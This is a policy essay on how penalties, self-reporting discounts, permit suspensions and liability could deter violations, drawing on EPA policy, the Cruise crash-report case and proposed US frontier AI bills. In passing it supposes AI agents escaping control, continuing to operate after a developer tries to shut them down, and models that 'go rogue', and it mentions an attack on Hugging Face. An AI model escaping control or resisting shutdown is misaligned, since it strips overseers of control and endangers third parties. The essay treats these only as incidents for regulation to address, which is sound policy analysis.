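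Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that forgiving most of the penalty for companies that report themselves doesn't have to make violations more attractive. A company will report a violation if the penalty for doing so is no higher than the penalty it expects for staying silent, which is the penalty for a hidden violation multiplied by the chance of detection. If a hidden violation carries a $100 million penalty and the chance of detection is 20%, a company that reports itself should pay just under $20 million. A company deciding whether to break the law then expects to lose about $20 million whether it plans to confess or hide, so the 80% discount leaves deterrence almost unchanged.

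The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to inspect companies that have already confessed. The result also holds if inspectors make mistakes. If they clear one in ten of the violators they examine, a violator that stays silent pays $18 million on average, so the discount for confessing has to be slightly larger.

With only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, the saving would be small. But Kaplow and Shavell note in a footnote that early warning of a toxic spill can also make the damage easier to limit. For AI, this could be the main benefit, because a developer that promptly reports an agent's escape gives other companies a chance to check their systems.

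The size of the discount should also depend on how much the authorities already know. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one when they have plenty. The same reasoning underlies EPA's condition that the company report the violation before a regulator would have found it.

EPA's discount follows a simpler rule than Kaplow and Shavell's, however. If B is the economic benefit and S the gravity component, a company that qualifies for the full discount pays B, and one that hides expects to pay p(B + S). Reporting is cheaper only if

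p > B / (B + S).

For the factory that bought its equipment late, the gain B is $1.43 million. Suppose the gravity component S is $4 million. With the full discount, the factory would pay only B if it reported, so reporting would be cheaper on average than hiding the violation when the chance of detection is above 26%. With the 75% discount it would pay $2.43 million, and reporting would be cheaper only above 45%. The full discount matches Kaplow and Shavell's when the whole penalty is B/p, the smallest that deters the violation. If the gravity component is too small to bring the whole penalty up to B/p, both committing the violation and hiding it are profitable.

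Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small. They also pointed out that some people underestimate the risk of punishment or don't realize they have broken a rule, and others know their own chance of being caught is unusually low. A developer has a good idea of which failures left traces outside the company, so a discount based on the average chance of detection would mostly attract reports of violations that were likely to come out anyway.

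### The Audit Policy since 2025

The policy is still in use, and EPA has recently emphasized it more. In *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025) told EPA's enforcement staff to promote voluntary audits and self-reporting so that companies "find and fix" problems. The law firm ArentFox Schiff tells clients in *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* that the new approach confirms the policy's importance.

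The same memo makes enforcement more cautious. Staff may find a violation only where the law is clear, and they need approval from EPA's head of enforcement before proposing an independent audit as part of a settlement. The memo still allows immediate formal action against companies that refuse to provide information or keep inspectors out. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, reports that some analysts see a risk of leniency. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) reports critics' fears that the agency's retreat will have lasting effects on public health.

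If enforcement weakens, the discount gives companies much less reason to report. If the factory's chance of being caught fell from 30% to 10%, hiding the violation would cost it $543,000 on average, compared with $1.43 million for reporting it. To make reporting cost no more than hiding, EPA would have to forgive the whole gravity component and more than half of the economic benefit, and the violation would be well worth committing at that discount.

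### When a report invites other claims

A regulator can forgive only its own penalty. A company that admits to contaminating a well may also have to compensate the people who drank from it, and it may lose customers. If these further costs come to D, a company that reports pays them for certain, while one that hides pays them only if someone finds out. It will report only if

r ≤ ps − (1 − p)D.

In the example with a $100 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection, further claims quickly use up the discount:

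| Further claims after exposure | Most a self-reporter would be willing to pay |
| --- | --- |
| None | $20 million |
| $10 million | $12 million |
| $25 million | Nothing |
| $50 million | Nothing; it would need a $20 million reward |

Low penalties make the problem worse. Under California's SB 53, a developer that hides a first violation with a 30% chance of detection faces an expected fine of at most $300,000. Even if the state waived the whole fine for developers that came forward, staying silent would cost less on average once further claims exceeded about $430,000. A developer that has seen California sue OpenAI would probably expect much larger claims.

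If a company faced $50 million of further claims, a $200 million penalty for hiding would make it willing to report, provided the regulator waived its fine entirely. Better detection would also help. At a 50% chance of being caught, the company would report even if it had to pay a $25 million fine and the penalty for hiding stayed at $100 million.

Lawmakers could instead limit how others can use a report, as the state AI laws do when they exempt incident reports from public-records requests. That protects the developer, but partly by disadvantaging people who might have had a good claim against it. Any discount also has to require a complete report, because a company may leave things out, as the self-driving car company Cruise did when it reported a crash to regulators.

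### What deters polluters

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, provide some of the strongest evidence that fines deter violations. They followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions, using the mills' monthly reports of two common water pollutants. The mills reported 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. They estimated how the probability of a violation changed after a fine, adjusting for differences between mills and for inspectors' tendency to visit mills they suspect.

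In the year after a fine, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Just over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so a fall of that size would bring the share below 1%. Nearly all of the fall came from a change in what mills believed about the regulator. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, and the extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. In the second year, the statewide reduction shrank to about 27%.

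Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine did, and the effect soon faded. By contrast, letters of complaint about European cookie banners worked quickly, perhaps because changing a banner costs almost nothing compared with changing how a mill handles its wastewater.

The mills measured their own pollution, so they could have lied more after a neighbor was fined. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reported violations were more common when an inspector was present. The small number of fines is a bigger limitation. They also estimate that a 1% larger fine reduces violations by 0.11%, but this figure comes largely from comparing years with a fine to years without one, so it is weak evidence about whether a $10 million fine deters much more than a $1 million fine.

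Even mills that already comply cut their pollution further after a regulator fines another mill, though the average mill releases only about half of what its permit allows. They may want a margin of safety in case something goes wrong. The extra cuts benefit the river, but they could be over-deterrence if they cost more than they are worth. A frontier developer that sees a competitor fined for inadequate testing might likewise run more tests than the law requires.

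*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had disclosed violations under EPA's Audit Policy with similar ones that had not. Regulators later shifted inspections away from the facilities that had disclosed. Those facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so regulators were apparently right to trust them. The penalty discount may not have caused the improvement, though, because a company that has already decided to clean up is more likely to report itself.

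The wider literature gives less support to fines on their own. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of many kinds of corporate offending and found little consistent effect from laws alone or from punishment alone. Results were more promising where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, sanctions and education. The paper mill results are compatible with this, because every mill in that study also had to report its pollution monthly and could expect about one inspection a year.

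Researchers have also disagreed about whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes that earlier field studies of regulated companies had estimated the two effects separately but not formally compared them. Some laboratory experiments, including one by Friesen (2012), found that raising the penalty deterred more than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment, the opposite of what Becker reported for felonies. These laboratory findings may not apply to AI developers, who have to guess the odds of punishment that laboratory subjects are told.

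Newer research supports treating repeat violators much more severely. EPA puts persistent violators of air pollution rules on a high-priority list, which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a model of plants' investment decisions to estimate that pollution damage would increase by 164% if total fines stayed the same but no longer rose for repeat violators. The exact figure depends on the model. The reasoning is that most plants fix a first problem cheaply, and the threat of escalation concentrates the pressure on those that don't.

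*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that bears directly on Illinois's AI audits. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In the experiment, some factories, selected at random, were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and knew their readings might be rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

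### What frontier AI laws have copied

Frontier AI laws resemble pollution law mostly in requiring companies to report on themselves. They have adopted less of the system that makes those reports reliable and violations unprofitable:

| Feature of pollution law | Closest equivalent in frontier AI laws |
| --- | --- |
| Penalty takes back the violator's gain | None; the state laws list only severity, and the gain is not among the AI Act's listed factors |
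| Ceiling rises with each day of a violation | $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois, only for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Heavier treatment of repeat violators | $3 million ceiling for later violations in New York and Illinois |
| Stated discount for self-reporting | None |
| Regular inspection | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028; the EU can evaluate models but has no fixed schedule |

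Adding economic benefit to the list of penalty factors would change little in the three states, where the maximum penalties are far below a $60 million gain. The EU's maximum is high enough to cover such a gain, and the Commission could treat the gain as part of a violation's gravity. It would need a method for valuing early releases, the part of the calculation that EPA never managed to automate.

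A self-reporting discount would be easier to copy, but it would need careful limits. Developers already have to report critical safety incidents, so a discount for those reports would reward them for obeying the law. It would make more sense for violations that nobody else is likely to notice, such as a promised test that a team quietly dropped. EPA's rule against rewarding discoveries from compulsory audits would be useful in Illinois, where developers face an annual audit. A developer could get the discount for reporting a missing test only if it found the problem before the auditor did, which would give it a reason to check its own records.

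## Cruise: an incomplete crash report and a suspended permit

A company's report on its own failure helps a regulator only if the report is complete. In October 2023 a self-driving car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's first reports did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. This was a much more serious sanction than the fines of about $2.1 million that Cruise later agreed to pay, in 2024.

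### What Cruise told regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The next morning Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Its staff didn't mention the dragging in either meeting. They meant to play a 45-second video that showed it, but the connection kept failing. Most Cruise employees at the DMV meeting remembered playing the whole video, but DMV officials remembered one that ended when the car first stopped.

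Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. Less than an hour later it filed a written crash report that omitted the dragging, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The follow-up report due ten days after the crash omitted it too. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3.

### The four sanctions

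| Date | Sanction | Legal basis | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 24, 2023 | DMV suspends permits for driverless testing and service | State rules on unsafe vehicles, misrepresentation and unreasonable risk | No end date |
| June 20, 2024 | State utilities commission accepts a settlement | Public Utilities Code, for withholding information | $112,500 |
| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA consent order | Federal vehicle safety law and NHTSA's crash-reporting order | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
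| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement | Federal charge of providing a false record to influence an investigation | $500,000 and three years of conditions |

Claims Journal (2024) and other outlets described the $112,500 as the most the utilities commission could impose. It was the maximum under one section of the code, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld full details of the crash. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offence, with each day a separate offence. Over 15 days, that would have come to $1.5 million, the figure Fortune (2024) reported. But the section applies only where the law sets no other penalty, so it may not have covered Cruise. The company first offered $75,000 and raised its offer after a judge asked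 why it shouldn't pay $112,500.

NHTSA's consent order doesn't explain how the $1.5 million penalty was calculated. Federal law counts each day of a reporting violation as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty in 2024 was about $27,000 a day. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 23, so the maximum for those two reports would be just under $1.5 million. The match may be a coincidence, since the order also settled NHTSA's claims over four other incomplete reports. The order also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks.

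In the criminal case, prosecutors agreed to hold off on prosecuting Cruise if it paid the fine, cooperated and ran a compliance program for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* lists the reasons for this leniency, including Cruise's cooperation and the departure of the employees it held responsible.

### Why the reports left out the dragging

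Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach the findings to its settlement motion, and Cruise (2024) published them in a filing with the commission. SFist (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, so the most detailed public account comes from the firm that Cruise and GM hired.

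More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, but Cruise had left the federal reports to a paralegal who said he did not know about it then. A deputy general counsel and a communications director had to approve his first draft. The deputy general counsel had discussed the dragging before that morning's NHTSA meeting, but nobody raised it during the review.

For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates and, in particular, how the pedestrian was doing. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and filed a report stating there were no updates. Cruise's procedures didn't require a lawyer to check the report.

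In the meetings, Cruise's staff wanted to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. They were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Senior managers missed important preparatory meetings, and different employees briefed different agencies without coordinating. The approach did work in a meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, whose officials noticed the second movement in the video and asked about it.

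Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but the law firm had not interviewed any regulators and relied mainly on Cruise's employees and records. In the later criminal settlement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. That admission isn't conclusive either, because a company may accept a charge to end a case cheaply.

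Cruise's conduct after the first day is harder to excuse. According to one employee's secondhand account, a colleague who had attended the DMV meeting said something like "we dodged a bullet". NHTSA told Cruise on October 13 that it should have disclosed the dragging, but Cruise took another three weeks to correct its written report. It did so at GM's urging, ten days after the DMV suspension. One of Cruise's lawyers had doubted that the correction was needed, thinking an upcoming recall notice would be enough.

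### Would a larger fine have prevented it?

A larger fine could not have made the paralegal include details he didn't know he was leaving out. It might have persuaded his managers to have a lawyer check every report, but the existing penalties should already have been enough to do that. Suppose that a legal review costs $2,000 and that one report in a hundred contains a serious omission. Catching each omission then costs $200,000. If NHTSA had a 30% chance of noticing an omission and fined the company $1.5 million for it, the expected penalty would be $450,000, which is more than the reviews would cost.

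Cruise might not have expected NHTSA to fine it for an incomplete description, and so might not have made that calculation. Some employees thought the form called only for an account of the collision. A few published fines, even if small, for incomplete reports might have corrected that belief better than a higher maximum fine.

A larger fine would matter more if the omission was deliberate. Cruise hoped to expand in San Francisco and met with the DMV's director about this the day after the crash, so staying silent about the dragging might have protected those plans. But silence would have been unlikely to keep the dragging hidden, because NHTSA had the full video within hours and three city agencies had watched it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. When exposure is that likely, even a moderate penalty should deter a company that considers the consequences.

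Cruise's managers took the permit more seriously than the fines. On the morning of the suspension, chief executive Kyle Vogt phoned the DMV's director to plead for another solution, a call he later described as a "Hail Mary". By contrast, the company offered to pay the utilities commission before any hearing.

Personal consequences might also have made employees more careful. Eleven people involved directly or indirectly in the briefings left Cruise, but the criminal charge named only the company. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* describes an earlier case in which Uber admitted that its staff had concealed a breach from a federal regulator. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief in 2022. The threat of prosecution could discourage a manager from hiding an incident, but it would do little to prevent a misunderstood message.

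### What the suspension cost Cruise

The three fines totaled $2.11 million. GM lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, so the fines equaled less than seven hours of that year's losses. They were about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since buying it in 2016. The settlement with the pedestrian, which SFist put at $8 million, was almost four times the fines combined.

The suspension did much more damage, though it is hard to say how much. It covered only driverless cars in California and still allowed tests with a safety driver. A few days later, Cruise chose to stop driverless operations in Texas and Arizona too, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. It then recalled all 950 of its cars to correct a software fault that would have needed fixing even if Cruise had reported the crash perfectly.

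In December 2023, after Vogt had resigned, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, about 900 jobs. The suspension probably contributed to the layoffs, because the company needed fewer people with no driverless service to run and its expansion on hold. Cruise's own nationwide pause and GM's wish to limit its losses also contributed.

An honest report might not have prevented the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for it. Two concerned the danger from the cars, and the DMV applied the other two to what Cruise had failed to disclose. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound", but it hadn't interviewed the DMV, so it couldn't know what the agency would have done about the dragging alone.

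GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The fines were too small to have influenced that decision. The suspension alone probably didn't lead GM to stop, because eight months into it GM still planned to invest another $850 million in Cruise, according to an EVMagz headline. But more than a year without driverless rides helped Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, get ahead.

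Waymo needed the same kinds of permits and kept expanding in San Francisco. The threat of suspension therefore didn't force robotaxis out of California, although it may have discouraged smaller companies from trying.

### When a company could lose its permit for telling the truth

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, while the first fine took more than eight months. The suspension also meant that Cruise had to act next. To get its permits back, it had to answer the DMV's questions, including why it had not shared complete data at the start.

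The drawback is that a company may hide an incident precisely because it fears losing its permit. Suppose the imaginary AI developer needed a permit and would lose $1.7 billion in revenue from a one-month suspension. It has had a serious incident that the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering on its own. If the regulator suspends half of the companies that report such incidents and all of those that hide them, the costs are:

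- reporting: 0.5 × $1.7 billion = $850 million
- hiding: 0.3 × $1.7 billion = $510 million

The developer would hide the incident. To change that, the regulator would have to add a fine of more than $1.1 billion for concealment, almost twice the maximum the EU's AI Act would allow for this developer. Alternatively, if the regulator suspended only one in five of the companies that report incidents honestly, reporting would cost $340 million on average, and the developer would report even without the fine.

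A regulator can't promise leniency for every honest report, since some products are too dangerous to leave in use. But it can limit the suspension to the dangerous activity, as the DMV did when it let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. It can also suspend a company for longer if it hid something. A discount on fines, like the one the EPA offers polluters that report their own violations, would make little difference to a developer worried about losing $1.7 billion in sales.

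### Incident reports from AI developers

A developer could easily repeat Cruise's mistake. An engineer may know that an agent kept operating after the company thought it had shut the agent down, while the lawyer who writes the incident report knows only about the initial escape. A report under California's SB 53 includes a "short and plain statement" describing the incident. NHTSA's form was more specific, but some Cruise employees still misread it. A form for AI incidents could include a separate question about what the model did after the developer first tried to stop it.

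The state AI laws let developers amend a report but don't require them to. NHTSA's reporting order requires updates by the middle of the month after a company receives new or materially different information. Even that rule doesn't clearly cover Cruise's omission, because the company already had the information when it filed its first report. A better rule would require a developer to correct a report as soon as anyone responsible for it learns that it is incomplete, whether or not the facts are new, and would penalize each day of delay.

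Lawmakers also have to decide whether an honest omission should lead to a fine. The utilities commission's rule against misleading it can apply even without intent to deceive. SB 53 has a good-faith exception, but in a case like Cruise's, a court would have to decide whether to consider what the report's author knew or what the company knew. If only the author's knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by assigning the report to someone who knew very little.

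None of the three state frontier AI laws requires a permit to train or release a model, so their regulators have no permit to suspend. California had to sue OpenAI to seek changes to its testing, while the DMV's order to Cruise took effect the day the agency issued it. The EU's power to request a model's withdrawal is closer to the DMV's, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

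## Bills in Congress: daily fines, power to block models, and liability

Several members of Congress want to give federal officials the kind of power that California's DMV used against Cruise, so they could stop a dangerous AI model within days. Some of their bills also contain fines that grow every day, and one would make developers pay for harm their models do to other people. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

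### The main proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares the three most recent bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two earlier proposals relied more on fines.

| Proposal | Main sanctions | Stronger state laws |
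| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | At least $1 million a day; no deployment without federal testing | Remain in force |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, draft of June 2026) | $1 million per violation | Blocked for three years, on most readings |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026; revised by Trahan in November) | In the July text, up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Blocked in July, allowed in November |
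| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, draft of December 2026) | Civil penalties, blocked releases, liability to third parties | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, December 2026) | No release without approval | Allowed |

Fines get less attention in the newest bills. The sponsors' outline of the SAFE AI Act calls for civil penalties and due process but gives no amounts (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, relies mainly on licensing.

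The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed penalty clauses. The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive developers' reports, could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation and ask for an injunction. Each day would count as a new violation. The developer would therefore get a court hearing before it paid anything. Failing to file a disclosure statement would cost $10,000 a day, ten times the amount in New York and Illinois.

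Most of the duties in the July text apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. That would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the state laws mostly exempt.

### What happens to the state laws

FRONTIER grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of that draft, introduced seven weeks later. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override the three state frontier laws, while *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, warns that it could. DLA Piper's reading seems safer, since Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a broad override.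 Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws.

The July text of FRONTIER would have stopped states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits or incident reports. It doesn't explain whether "new" excludes laws that states have already passed. California could still have enforced general laws, such as the consumer law it used in its suit against OpenAI.

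This override would have raised the fine for some violations. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a late incident report under SB 53, and could have sought up to $1 million a day under FRONTIER. But California would have lost the power to add duties of its own. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision instead sets minimum rules that states can exceed. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July bill, has not formally joined the new one.

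### How a daily fine works

A daily fine for AI developers, like the daily maximums in US pollution law, would give a company that is already breaking the law a reason to stop. Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier hides an incident it should have reported, and so keeps $200,000 a day in sales it would otherwise lose. If the fine is a single $1 million and the chance of detection is 30%, hiding the incident costs $300,000 on average however long it lasts, so it becomes profitable on the second day. If the fine is $1 million a day, each further day costs another $300,000 on average, which is more than the sales it protects. Once the authorities find out, each day of delay costs the full $1 million, which gives the developer a stronger reason to file the report.

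FRONTIER would also require more of these reports than SB 53 does, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

Daily fines work badly for a release that has already happened. Suppose the imaginary developer releases its model eight weeks early to gain $60 million, then runs the tests it had promised in its safety framework. If a court counts all 56 days, the maximum fine is $56 million and the expected fine is about $17 million, so the early release is still profitable. Deterring it would take a daily maximum of about $3.6 million. If the court counts only the day of release as a violation, the maximum fine is $1 million. The fine also stops growing when the developer finishes the tests, even if someone has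 already used the model to do harm.

A daily fine grows while a violation goes undetected. If a whistleblower reveals after two years that a promised test never took place, FRONTIER's maximum fine is $730 million, more than enough to deter the early release at a 30% chance of detection. This partly makes up for weak enforcement, but it also makes honest mistakes expensive. A developer might reasonably decide that an incident doesn't need reporting and learn a year later that a court disagrees. The maximum fine would then be $365 million, and a 2% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $7.3 million. FRONTIER's good-faith exception wouldn't apply, because it covers only statements in the reports that developers publish with new models. A judge could set a much lower fine, though, because $1 million a day is the maximum.

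The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying a model, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day for violations. A year-long violation, however minor, would cost at least $365 million unless a court found the fine unconstitutionally excessive. The bill has no appeal procedure of its own. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days.

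A minimum fine of $1 million a day would be a much heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. The imaginary developer sells about $55 million in services a day, so it could pay the minimum and keep selling an untested model. For a company with $50 million in annual revenue, the minimum would be about seven times its daily sales. A fine set as a percentage of daily turnover, like the EU's periodic penalties for AI systems, would put more equal pressure on both companies.

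### The case for stopping a model first

Fines are a poor main defense against catastrophe, however large they are. A company can't pay more than it has, and a fine doesn't retrieve model weights that criminals have already copied. Fines also apply only when a developer breaks a rule, and a developer can follow its safety framework exactly and still build a dangerous model. A power to block a model can depend on how dangerous the model is, whether or not the developer did anything wrong.

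Stopping a model before release also costs the developer much less than withdrawing it afterwards. The imaginary developer can keep selling its older models during an eight-week delay, so it loses only $60 million, or $7.5 million a week. Withdrawing a model that all its sales depend on would cost it about $385 million a week. A regulator that can act only after release will probably hesitate longer, because its mistakes would be much more expensive.

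MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release and let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

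Under the July text of FRONTIER, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A suspension order would take effect when the developer received it and normally also cover modified copies and new models trained largely on the original's outputs. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee considering the bill, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

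A developer that defied the order could owe up to $10 million a day. That is less than a fifth of the imaginary developer's daily sales, so the fine alone might not stop it. But a court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. That might deter executives who would treat the fine as a business expense. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, only fines back the power to have general-purpose models withdrawn.

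FRONTIER has a gap in its penalties for dangers short of an emergency. The largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors to report at least every six months on whether the developers' safeguards were adequate. If an assessor found a serious weakness, the developer would have to say how it planned to respond, but the July text lists no fine for rejecting the assessor's advice. Unless the danger were imminent or the developer had also broken its own framework, the main pressure to act would come from publication of the findings.

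### Delay, mistakes and political misuse

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on a risk that nobody can measure well. Suppose a hold would eliminate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 billion disaster, and the developer's loss is a fair measure of what the delay costs society. A hold of up to four weeks would then be worthwhile. The limit falls to less than three days if the chance is one in ten thousand, and rises to 40 weeks if it is one in a hundred.

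The default matters when the regulator is short of staff. A licensing system makes every model wait for approval, so an understaffed office would either delay safe models along with dangerous ones or approve models without reviewing them properly. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, the same office would let dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a proposed federal framework, warns that an approval requirement is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. SAFE would use government testers, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations.

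FRONTIER also gives developers limited protection against a mistaken order. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to prove the case and decide within 30 days of the request. But the Secretary would choose who ran the hearing. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could consider only constitutional claims against the first, provisional one. A provisional order could last 45 days, which would cost the imaginary developer almost $2.5 billion if it covered a model that all its sales depended on. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal, but the order would stay in force in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

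The same power could help an administration punish a company it disliked or spare one it favored. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, and FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one. Because this definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the disaster itself, a Secretary could apply it to many capable models. The bill does require written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and publication of final orders, with redactions. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also emphasizes that no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds by another route. But an official who gave a different reason, such as export control, might avoid that limit. The bill also provides no remedy if the Secretary ignores a real danger from a favored company.

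I think these objections favor a narrow emergency power with quick review by a judge, at least until the government has enough evaluators to run a licensing system. The country would still depend on officials noticing the danger in time. SAFE's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

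### Making developers pay for harm

Liability would leave the choice of precautions to developers, who usually know more about their models than regulators do. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim could recover its losses without waiting for an attorney general to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability as the part of a regulatory system that creates consequences for breaching other duties, but notes that turning this principle into a usable standard would take a lot of work.

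Ordinary damages cover only the harm that happened. If an escaped agent does $5 million of damage in an accident that reveals the same model could have caused a disaster, the developer pays only $5 million. After a disaster, the developer may go bankrupt before paying for most of the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to solve both problems in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes extra, punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of harm too large for any company to pay for or insure against. Unlike most punitive damages, they would not require malice or recklessness. He also wants developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance and to be liable even if they were careful.

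Let P be the chance of a disaster, U the part of its cost that the developer could not pay, and m the chance that a smaller accident leads to a successful lawsuit first. In a simple version of Weil's idea, the punitive damages should be

D = PU/m.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 billion disaster and the developer can pay at most $20 billion. The unpaid harm, U, would be $10 billion, so the expected unpaid harm is $10 million. If there is a 5% chance of a smaller accident, the punitive damages for that accident should be $200 million. The developer's expected punitive damages are then $10 million, equal to the expected unpaid harm. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the punitive damages rise to $19.6 billion, nearly everything the developer has.

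A court would have to estimate P and m for an event that never happened, and doubling P doubles the damages. The US Constitution may also prevent awards this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. The two awards above are 40 and 3,920 times the $5 million in actual damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. A statute might be easier to defend than a jury's calculation, but Weil's reasoning depends on punishing a company for endangering people who never sued.

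Large damages for near misses would also make developers more reluctant to admit them. An accident inside a laboratory may have no victim who could sue, and a company could quietly settle with an outside victim. Some disasters might come without a smaller accident first. Liability seems better suited to risks that produce many visible, modest harms than to the risk of a single catastrophe.

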